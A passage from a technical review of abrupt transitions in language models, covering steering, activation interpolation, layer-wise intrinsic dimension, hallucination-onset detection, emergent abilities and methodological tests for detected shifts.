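an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. As x rises steadily from −6 to 6, p goes from 0.2 per cent to 99.8 per cent, but most of the change happens in the middle. Between x = −2 and x = 2, a third of the distance, p rises from 12 to 88 per cent. The quantity x is the log-odds of yes, because it equals ln(p/(1 − p)).

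Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that a formula of this kind predicts how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two interventions. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, chosen to fit personalities such as narcissism or moral nihilism. They put up to 128 examples of in-character answers in the prompt, and added a steering vector to the activations. Their formula for the log-odds of an in-character answer is

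x = am + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the model's answers. The constant b is the model's initial leaning, which is strongly negative for most of these personalities. Each further example counts for less than the one before, which is why N has an exponent below 1.

As an invented example of how the two interventions combine, let b = −6, a = 1, γ = 1 and 1 − α = 0.5. Without steering, x reaches zero at 36 examples, and above that the model is more likely than not to answer in character. With 16 examples, x is −2 and the probability is 12 per cent. Steering with a strength of 2 raises it to 50 per cent, and a strength of 4 raises it to 88 per cent. A modest amount of steering therefore changes the probability much more near the boundary than far from it, where it has almost no effect.

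Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths that they had left out of the fit. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, though any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place would correlate well with such data. Predicting the number of examples at which the answers switch is a better test, and the correlation there was 0.97. The researchers also report results for two other models of similar size.

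If the formula is right, an activation detector could easily miss the switch. For a detector that uses only the answers, the Fisher information (a measure of how fast a distribution changes) is p(1 − p) times the square of the rate at which x changes. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at the boundary to about 0.002 at x = ±6, so the curve has a sharp peak. But if the activations encode x along one direction with constant noise, they move by the same amount with each equal increase in steering strength, and the activation detector's curve is flat. Finding the boundary would require knowing which direction encodes x and where along it the answer changes.

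Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's answers rather than reading x from its activations, so they did not test this directly. They also used labels to build the steering vector, which is the average activation over prompts that show the trait minus the average over prompts that don't. Steering had a linear effect only over a limited range of strengths and in one or a few layers. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect.

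They describe the regions on either side of the boundary as phases, which fits the looser definition of a transition but not the physicist's. In a magnet below its critical temperature, the log-odds of pointing up rather than down are roughly 2hMN/T, where h is the external field, M is the size of the magnetisation and N is the number of spins. The log-odds grow faster with h in a larger magnet, so the S-curve steepens into a jump as N increases. In the formula for Llama, the log-odds rise by a fixed amount, a, for each unit of steering, however many examples the prompt contains. Adding examples to the prompt therefore moves the boundary but doesn't make the response to steering sharper.

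### Moving activations between two prompts

In the formula, the sharpness comes entirely from converting scores into probabilities. Other experiments found sharp switches earlier in the computation. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded the last token's vector after the first layer for two prompts, A and B. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced this vector with

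A + t(B − A),

using 50 values of t from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the last token's vector after the final layer had moved from its original value.

In one pair of prompts, the text "The house at the end of the street was" continued with either "very" or "in". As t increased, the final vector of Qwen2-0.5B hardly moved at first, then jumped and settled near its new value. The difference in score between the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve. When the two prompts' last words were close in meaning, such as "mist" and "dust" after "a cloud of", the final vector moved at a nearly constant rate.

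Janiak and colleagues interpret this as evidence of stable regions in activation space. Small changes to an activation have little effect on the output within a region, but the output changes quickly when the activation crosses a boundary. They suggest that similar prompts fall in the same region and dissimilar prompts fall in different ones. The method needs no labels, though a person must judge which pairs of prompts are similar.

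They also measured how steep the curve was at its steepest point for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. It was steeper in the larger models of both families they compared, Qwen2 (three models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and OLMo (two models with 1 and 7 billion). It also grew steeper during OLMo's training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. They report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

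This sharpening with size resembles the test physicists use for a true transition, but two or three separately trained models are too few to show how the trend would continue at larger sizes. The intermediate vectors may also be less relevant to normal behaviour, because the model may never produce a vector halfway between A and B when it reads ordinary text. For the unrelated prompts, even t = 1 is artificial, because the last token's vector comes from the second prompt while the rest of the context comes from the first.

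The choice of layer determines whether a detector could find these boundaries. Just after the first layer, the vector moves in a straight line at constant speed, so nothing marks the switch. After the final layer, the vector jumps at the switch, and a detector could find that jump without labels. The layers in between turn the steady movement into an abrupt one. One possible reason is that attention turns scores into weights with the same kind of formula that turns token scores into probabilities, so small changes in score can quickly redirect attention.

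When Janiak and colleagues replaced the vector after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump. Replacing the vector later leaves fewer layers to sharpen the response. This may also help explain why Bigelow and colleagues found a linear effect in a model where a different intervention produces a jump, since they steered along one chosen direction, at a layer where steering worked, and over a limited range.

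### Changes from layer to layer

Researchers also use the word "phase" for stretches of a model's layers. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models with 6.5 to 8 billion weights. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer represents a token with a vector of 4,096 numbers. For every layer, they collected the last token's vector from each of 10,000 passages of 20 tokens. They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of these vectors as in the physics studies, but used more distant neighbours to reduce the effect of noise.

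The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below 4,096, and peaked in the middle of the network. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words greatly reduced the peak, and untrained models had none. In Pythia, the peak grew during training.

Finding the peak required no labels, but to interpret it, Cheng and colleagues trained probes on labelled sentences at each layer. The accuracy of probes for sentence length started to fall at or shortly before the peak. Probes for word order and for whether a sentence makes sense generally reached their best accuracy within the peak. They conclude that the model moves from superficial to abstract processing, and that this is a phase transition rather than a gradual refinement.

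The peak covers about 14 of 32 layers, so "abrupt" is a generous description. Its edges are also partly a convention. Cheng and colleagues place the end at the first point after the maximum where the curve changes from bending down to bending up. They place the start at the last layer before the maximum where the dimension is at or below about that height.

A more basic objection is that a boundary between layers separates stages of one computation, not two states of a model. A metal bar heated at one end may be liquid there and solid at the other. Finding the boundary along the bar is different from finding the melting point, which requires changing the temperature. Every text passes through the early and middle layers, whatever answer the model gives, so layer 5 and layer 15 don't produce two kinds of output that a user could compare.

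A layer profile is evidence of a transition only if it changes when something else varies. Cheng and Antonello (2024) report in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that the first stage of processing takes up fewer layers as training continues. Cheng and colleagues found a related pattern across finished models, where the peak tended to begin earlier in models that predicted the next token better. The rank correlation between the peak's onset and the average prediction error was 0.65. It was calculated from 15 combinations of model and text collection, but these included only five models, so the points aren't independent. Neither result shows an abrupt change in behaviour, though a sudden shift in the profile between two checkpoints would be worth investigating.

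The location of a boundary also depends on the measurement. In the phase diagram by Song and colleagues, trained models typically enter the working phase 11 per cent of the way through the network, or around layer 4 of 32, before the peak in intrinsic dimension begins. The participation ratio in their study changes little with depth, apart from a slight early rise. Song and colleagues measured all the tokens within a document, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many passages, so both results can be correct. Neither identifies a single layer at which the model's processing changes.

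### Change within one answer

A model can also change partway through an answer, for example when it stops following a source document and starts making things up, which researchers call hallucination. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats the first hallucinated token as a change point and asks how soon a monitor can detect it. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers with hallucinated passages marked by people. In the test set, 943 of the 2,700 answers contain at least one hallucination.

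The classic tool for this problem is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each token, the monitor updates a running total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(Xₜ)/p₀(Xₜ)]),

where Xₜ is a set of measurements on token t, p₀ is the distribution of such measurements for faithful tokens and p₁ is the distribution for hallucinated ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose faithful tokens contribute −1 on average, hallucinated ones contribute +2, and the threshold is 8. The total then stays near zero in faithful text and sets off the alarm after about four hallucinated tokens. A single odd token that contributes +3 has no lasting effect, because the next three faithful tokens cancel it.

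This setting has a theoretical limit on how quickly a monitor can detect a switch. Itkin estimates that each hallucinated token provides 3.5 units of evidence on average. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 tokens requires about 4.6 units (ln 100), so even an ideal monitor needs about 1.3 tokens to detect the switch.

Real monitors were much slower. The best one combined CUSUM with a small recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It detected only 24 per cent of onsets, with an average delay of 11.5 tokens. A simpler classifier that scored each token separately detected 40 per cent, with an average delay of 17.9 tokens. When Itkin counted a missed onset as a delay until the end of the answer, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

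In practice, a user would get late alarms and many false ones. Hallucinated passages in RAGTruth last about 11 tokens on average, so a typical alarm would come near the end of one. At a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens, about 70 per cent of clean answers of about 120 tokens would trigger at least one, if false alarms occurred independently.

The 33 measurements for each token include statistics of the text, the probabilities the model gave its tokens, and the output of software that estimates whether one text follows from another. None are activations, so the results don't show how well activations would work. Itkin suggests that probes of a model's internal state could provide better evidence, and cites a 2026 study by Alvarez and Baheri that uses the geometry of hidden states to locate the first error in a chain of reasoning.

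The study shows that labels supply p₁, the description of what the monitor should look for. Without p₁, a monitor can learn only what normal text looks like and react to any departure from it, so a change of topic or the start of a list might also trigger it. It would also need text known to be free of hallucinations. An unlabelled method using the same measurements has less information than these monitors, which missed most onsets even with labels.

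### Model size

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and reports phase transitions that depend on the subject matter. Anderson recorded final-layer vectors while the models wrote out their reasoning in more than 25,000 sequences on law, science, mathematics and code. The main measurement was the number of principal components needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance.

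| Subject | Measurement | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Components for 95% of variance | 501 | 274 |
| Science | Components for 95% of variance | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | Components for 95% of variance | 501 | 501 |
| Code | Silhouette score | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Anderson calls the change on law questions "crystallisation". The clusters for code became better separated, and Anderson describes code as forming a lattice of distinct strategies. The only label these measurements need is the subject of each question.

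Comparing models of two sizes can show that they differ, but not that anything changed abruptly between those sizes. The fall from 501 to 274 components could have happened all at once at some intermediate size, or it could just as well have been a steady decline of about 17 per cent with each doubling in size.

The two models also differ in more than size, because they belong to different versions of Llama. The value 501 appears three times in the table, which suggests that some part of the analysis, such as the number of samples, imposed a ceiling. If so, the law result would understate the fall, and the mathematics result could hide a change. A family with many sizes, such as Pythia, would allow a better test, since a real jump should fall between two neighbouring sizes.

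## How can a real change be told from an artefact of measurement?

The main dispute about whether sharp changes in language models are real also began with comparisons of models of different sizes. From about 2022, researchers reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lack and that appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers, while the models improve steadily.

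### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
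| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As models in a family get larger, p might rise and the number of wrong tokens fall smoothly, but the share of correct answers would stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. A small test set exaggerates the effect. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 90 per cent of the time, so it seems to lack the skill entirely.

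Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of correct answers jumped with model size. The same outputs improved smoothly with model size when scored by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

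They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for it appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those rules. Finally, they produced jumps on purpose. The error of an image-compressing network fell smoothly as the network grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

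Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. An all-or-nothing score can also be the right one, since a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. But if the jump comes from the score, anyone who tracks p could predict it.

Detectors that compare output distributions don't need a scoring rule, but a low sampling temperature can act as a threshold and make a small change look large. Suppose the probabilities of two answers change from 51 and 49 per cent to 49 and 51. At a temperature of 1, the total variation distance is 0.02. Near zero temperature, the model almost always gives the more likely answer, so the distance is close to 1.

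### Jumps in continuous measures

Some abrupt changes remain when researchers use scores without a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain value. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, began to improve at the same point. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that changing the metric does not remove the jumps in several other tasks either, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

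A continuous score can still misrepresent how abrupt a change is. A probability can rise steeply while the log-odds rise at a constant rate, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula for steering. A change that is abrupt when plotted against training loss can also look gradual when plotted against time, because the loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later.

The losses on separate tasks are better evidence, because they are what training reduces. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained a transformer on an artificial language with grammar rules and restrictions on which words go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects go together rose from almost zero to almost perfect, and the loss on every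 task dropped. The drop looked smoother in the total loss, as with the hidden changes that POLCA is designed to find.

A jump can also appear in a model's activations, where there are no answers to score. For example, Song and colleagues found a drop in inertia in Pythia.

### Axes, checkpoint spacing and outliers

A logarithmic time axis can make smooth learning look like a transition. Suppose a skill approaches its maximum as 1 − e^(−t/1,000), where t is the training step. Improvement is fastest at the start and slows continuously, so no later step stands out. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve is S-shaped and steepest at step 1,000. It reaches 10 per cent at step 100, 63 per cent at step 1,000 and over 99.99 per cent at step 10,000.

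The spacing of checkpoints can have a similar effect. Pythia's developers saved the weights at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at every thousandth step. If a model changes by one unit each time the step count doubles, neighbouring checkpoints differ by about one unit up to step 2,000. The difference then falls to 0.58 between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and to 0.14 between steps 10,000 and 11,000. A detector that compares neighbouring checkpoints would therefore show a plateau ending at step 2,000, even though nothing special happened to the model there.

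Several of Pythia's reported milestones lie close to this point. Van der Wal and colleagues found one of them, where models stop answering test questions at random. They didn't find it by comparing neighbouring checkpoints, so the spacing can't have created it. But they tested only steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000 in that region, so its timing is approximate.

Two detectors can also place a change at very different training steps in the same data. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model for 30,800 steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how strongly it preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from 67 categories. In nine categories, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences early in training and the grammatical ones later. One detector put the change at step 20,367 on average, and the other at step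 6,994.

The detector with the later average date calculates the mean preference before and after each boundary, and picks the boundary where the two means differ most. If the preference rises in a straight line over equally spaced checkpoints, this difference is the same for every boundary. With the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is always 2. Noise then determines which boundary is picked, and it has most influence near the ends of the run, where one of the means comes from only a few checkpoints. This may be why the detector's dates for individual categories ranged from step 350 to step 30,000, while the other detector's stayed between 3,450 and 9,750. The checkpoints were also closer together early in training, so early behaviour had extra weight in the means.

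A single odd checkpoint can produce a peak too, as Arnold and colleagues found with Pythia's answers to short prompts.

### A claimed transition in a small transformer

Hong and Hong (2025) tried to answer the objections about axes and thresholds in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and plotted everything against training steps on a linear axis. They report a transition between steps 230 and 250 in all five training runs. Around then, the number of different misspelled words peaked, and the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.

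Hong and Hong's main evidence is a measure of how evenly the correct words are spread. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by the mean. This ratio, the dispersion, is 1 for rare events scattered at random. During training, it fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect ones. They interpret this swap as the model starting to use words in an ordered way.

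A simpler model produces the same swap. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of every other word. The number of correct words in a 21-word window then has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so the dispersion is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the dispersion falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. Such a rise in the share of correct words is enough to produce the swap, whether it is sudden or gradual.

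Hong and Hong also measured how far the counts depart from a Poisson distribution, the usual one for rare random events. In the simple model this measure too depends only on q, although they treat it as separate confirmation. The simple model doesn't explain the brief cusps they report in both measures during the transition.

Hong and Hong's method also has a hidden threshold. They mostly had the model choose the most likely next character, so a slight change in probability could change the text completely. The timing of the transition is also uncertain, because they describe step 300 as approaching it and step 350 as part of it. The linear axis rules out one artefact, and the agreement between runs suggests that something happened at about this time, but it could have been a fairly quick improvement in spelling. They leave testing whether the change sharpens in larger systems to future work,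 and they didn't examine activations.

### Tests for a detected shift

Comparing the data with a simpler model is one of several tests that can rule out a false transition.

| Test | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Save more checkpoints around the peak | A gradual change that wide spacing hides, or one odd checkpoint |
| Shuffle the values of the control parameter and rerun the detector | A peak that comes from noise |
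| Run the detector on a baseline without the supposed mechanism | A change that doesn't need the mechanism |
| Train again with other random seeds | An accident of one training run |
| Repeat the measurement on larger systems | A crossover, if the change keeps getting sharper |
| Use prompts that played no part in finding the peak | A peculiarity of the original prompts |

One test is to randomly shuffle the control parameter values among the samples and rerun the detector. If it often finds an equally high peak, the original peak is probably noise. But shuffling destroys gradual trends as well as sudden changes, so a steady drift also passes this test. To rule out a drift, researchers need a baseline that changes at a constant rate, such as simulated activations whose average moves by the same amount at every step.

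The shuffled runs should also repeat the whole search. Suppose a researcher tries 32 layers and five window widths, and each of the 160 combinations has a 1 per cent chance of a false peak. If the combinations are independent, the chance of at least one false peak is 80 per cent. The highest peak in the real data should therefore be compared with the highest peak across all 160 combinations in each shuffled data set. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about BIG-Bench, where 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families give researchers tens of thousands of chances to find a jump.

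The word-frequency model in which Arnold and colleagues found a peak near T = 0.5 is a good example of a baseline. For changes during training, the baseline could be a network that can't form the supposed mechanism, such as one with too few layers.

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes with ten seeds each, and non-random answers appeared around step 1,000 regardless of the seed, so chance in a single run can't explain the change. But all the runs used the same batch size and training settings, so a shared cause, such as the learning rate schedule, could still explain it. Testing the schedule's effect would require runs that vary it.

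A detector could also find a change at the same step in every run even though the models end up giving different answers to many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of different runs using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally likely options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of questions.

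New prompts need to differ from the old ones in form, not just in subject. Pythia's peak between 2020 and 2021 probably comes from the tokenizer, so it might remain with any number of new prompts that contain the same numbers.

### Changing the mechanism

A change that passes all these tests can still have a different cause from the one a researcher proposes. Two things that happen at the same point in training may both result from a third. To test the proposed cause, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether the change moves or disappears.

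In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on examples that each contained two pictures of handwritten characters with random labels, followed by a picture of one of the same two characters. The model had to find the matching picture and copy its label, which is the job of an induction head. At first, it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 per cent.

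The researchers suspected that several parts of the mechanism had to develop together, and they illustrated the idea with three quantities whose product must reach a target. In the simplest case, the quantities are the numbers a, b and c, the target is 1 and the loss is

½(1 − abc)².

Training changes a at the rate (1 − abc)bc, so a hardly moves while b and c are small. If all three start at 0.1, they take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5 and only 1.4 more to reach 0.9. Their product rises from 0.001 to 0.125 in the first stretch and to 0.73 in the second. If we fix b and c at 1, a changes at the rate 1 − a, so the loss falls fastest at the start and there is no plateau. The sharp drop in the loss is real, but none of the three numbers changes abruptly when trained alone.

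Singh and colleagues did the equivalent in the transformer by replacing some of its activations with the correct ones throughout training, which they call clamping. When they supplied all the information about preceding tokens that the first layer normally provides, the transition took 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the step that copies the label, the loss fell smoothly from the start. They conclude that the jump comes from three interacting parts of the mechanism: passing on information about the preceding token, finding the match, and copying the label.

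Making either part slower to learn also delayed the jump in the full model. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the matching part, and adding more labels slowed only the copying part.

Removing one component from a trained model can make that component look unimportant if others can replace it. Singh and colleagues found this with induction heads. Deleting the strongest head lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point, and deleting any other head had almost no effect, yet the strongest head alone achieved 98 per cent accuracy.

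Olsson and colleagues (2022) tested induction heads by modifying the architecture so that each attention head could combine information from the current token and the one before it. An induction head then no longer needs help from an earlier layer. With this modification, one-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, also developed the ability to use earlier context, and deeper models developed it sooner than usual. This is strong evidence that the formation of induction heads determines when the change happens, because the timing shifted when the heads became easier to form.

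*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes the opposite kind of intervention. The researchers trained masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. Early in training, some attention heads suddenly began to link grammatically related words, and the loss fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the models improved on tests of grammar. These changes were abrupt even when measured with continuous metrics. When the researchers added a training penalty that discouraged this attention pattern, the models failed to develop normal grammatical ability. This failure is hard to explain as general damage from the penalty, because applying the penalty only briefly, early in training, made the finished models better.

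Each of these experiments required a hypothesis about the mechanism. A detector that works without labels can't supply one. Researchers can use its peak to decide where to look, but they still need a hypothesis before they can design an intervention.

### Predicting a change in advance

As Barez and colleagues warn, nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually start with a run in which they know that behaviour jumped, then search its earlier checkpoints for an internal quantity that moved first. With enough candidates, this search can succeed by chance. If ten unrelated quantities each peak at a random time, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one peaks in the tenth of training just before the jump. Studies that include only runs with a jump also can't show how often the same signal appears when no jump follows.

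Lubana and colleagues come closer to a prediction. Their model never sees most of the valid combinations of words, but it might infer a missing one from a chain of others. For example, if men walk, men are tall and lawyers are tall, then lawyers can probably walk. If the links between things and properties form at random, then by percolation theory a large connected cluster should appear at about √(EK) links, where E is the number of things and K the number of properties. Quadrupling the number of properties should therefore double the training time the model needs to generalise to new combinations.

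Two measures of whether the model described things correctly followed this rule. On a third task, putting scrambled sentences in order, the delay grew as K^1.5, so four times as many properties meant an eightfold delay. Lubana and colleagues don't explain this difference. They developed the theory to explain curves they had already measured, so comparing it with those curves is a numerical check rather than a test of a prediction. The curves kept much the same shape as K increased, whereas a percolation transition should get sharper in a larger system.

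A prospective test of a detector would need stricter rules.

1. Choose the detector, layers, prompts and alarm threshold before training starts.
2. Analyse each checkpoint as it arrives, using no later data.
3. Record what each alarm predicts and by when it should happen.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the alarms measure the model's behaviour.
5. Include runs without a jump, and count false alarms as well as missed jumps.

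The second rule excludes many existing methods in their current form. Arnold and colleagues' wide-window detector compares six checkpoints on each side of a trial point. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, it can't evaluate a point until more than 5,000 steps later, by which time the behaviour may already have changed.

The detector should also have to outperform a prediction based only on the training step. Pythia models start to give non-random answers around step 1,000 with every seed tested, so anyone who has seen one run can predict when the next will change without looking at its activations. A more informative test would change when the jump happens, as Singh and colleagues did by adding labels, and check whether the time of detection changes with it.
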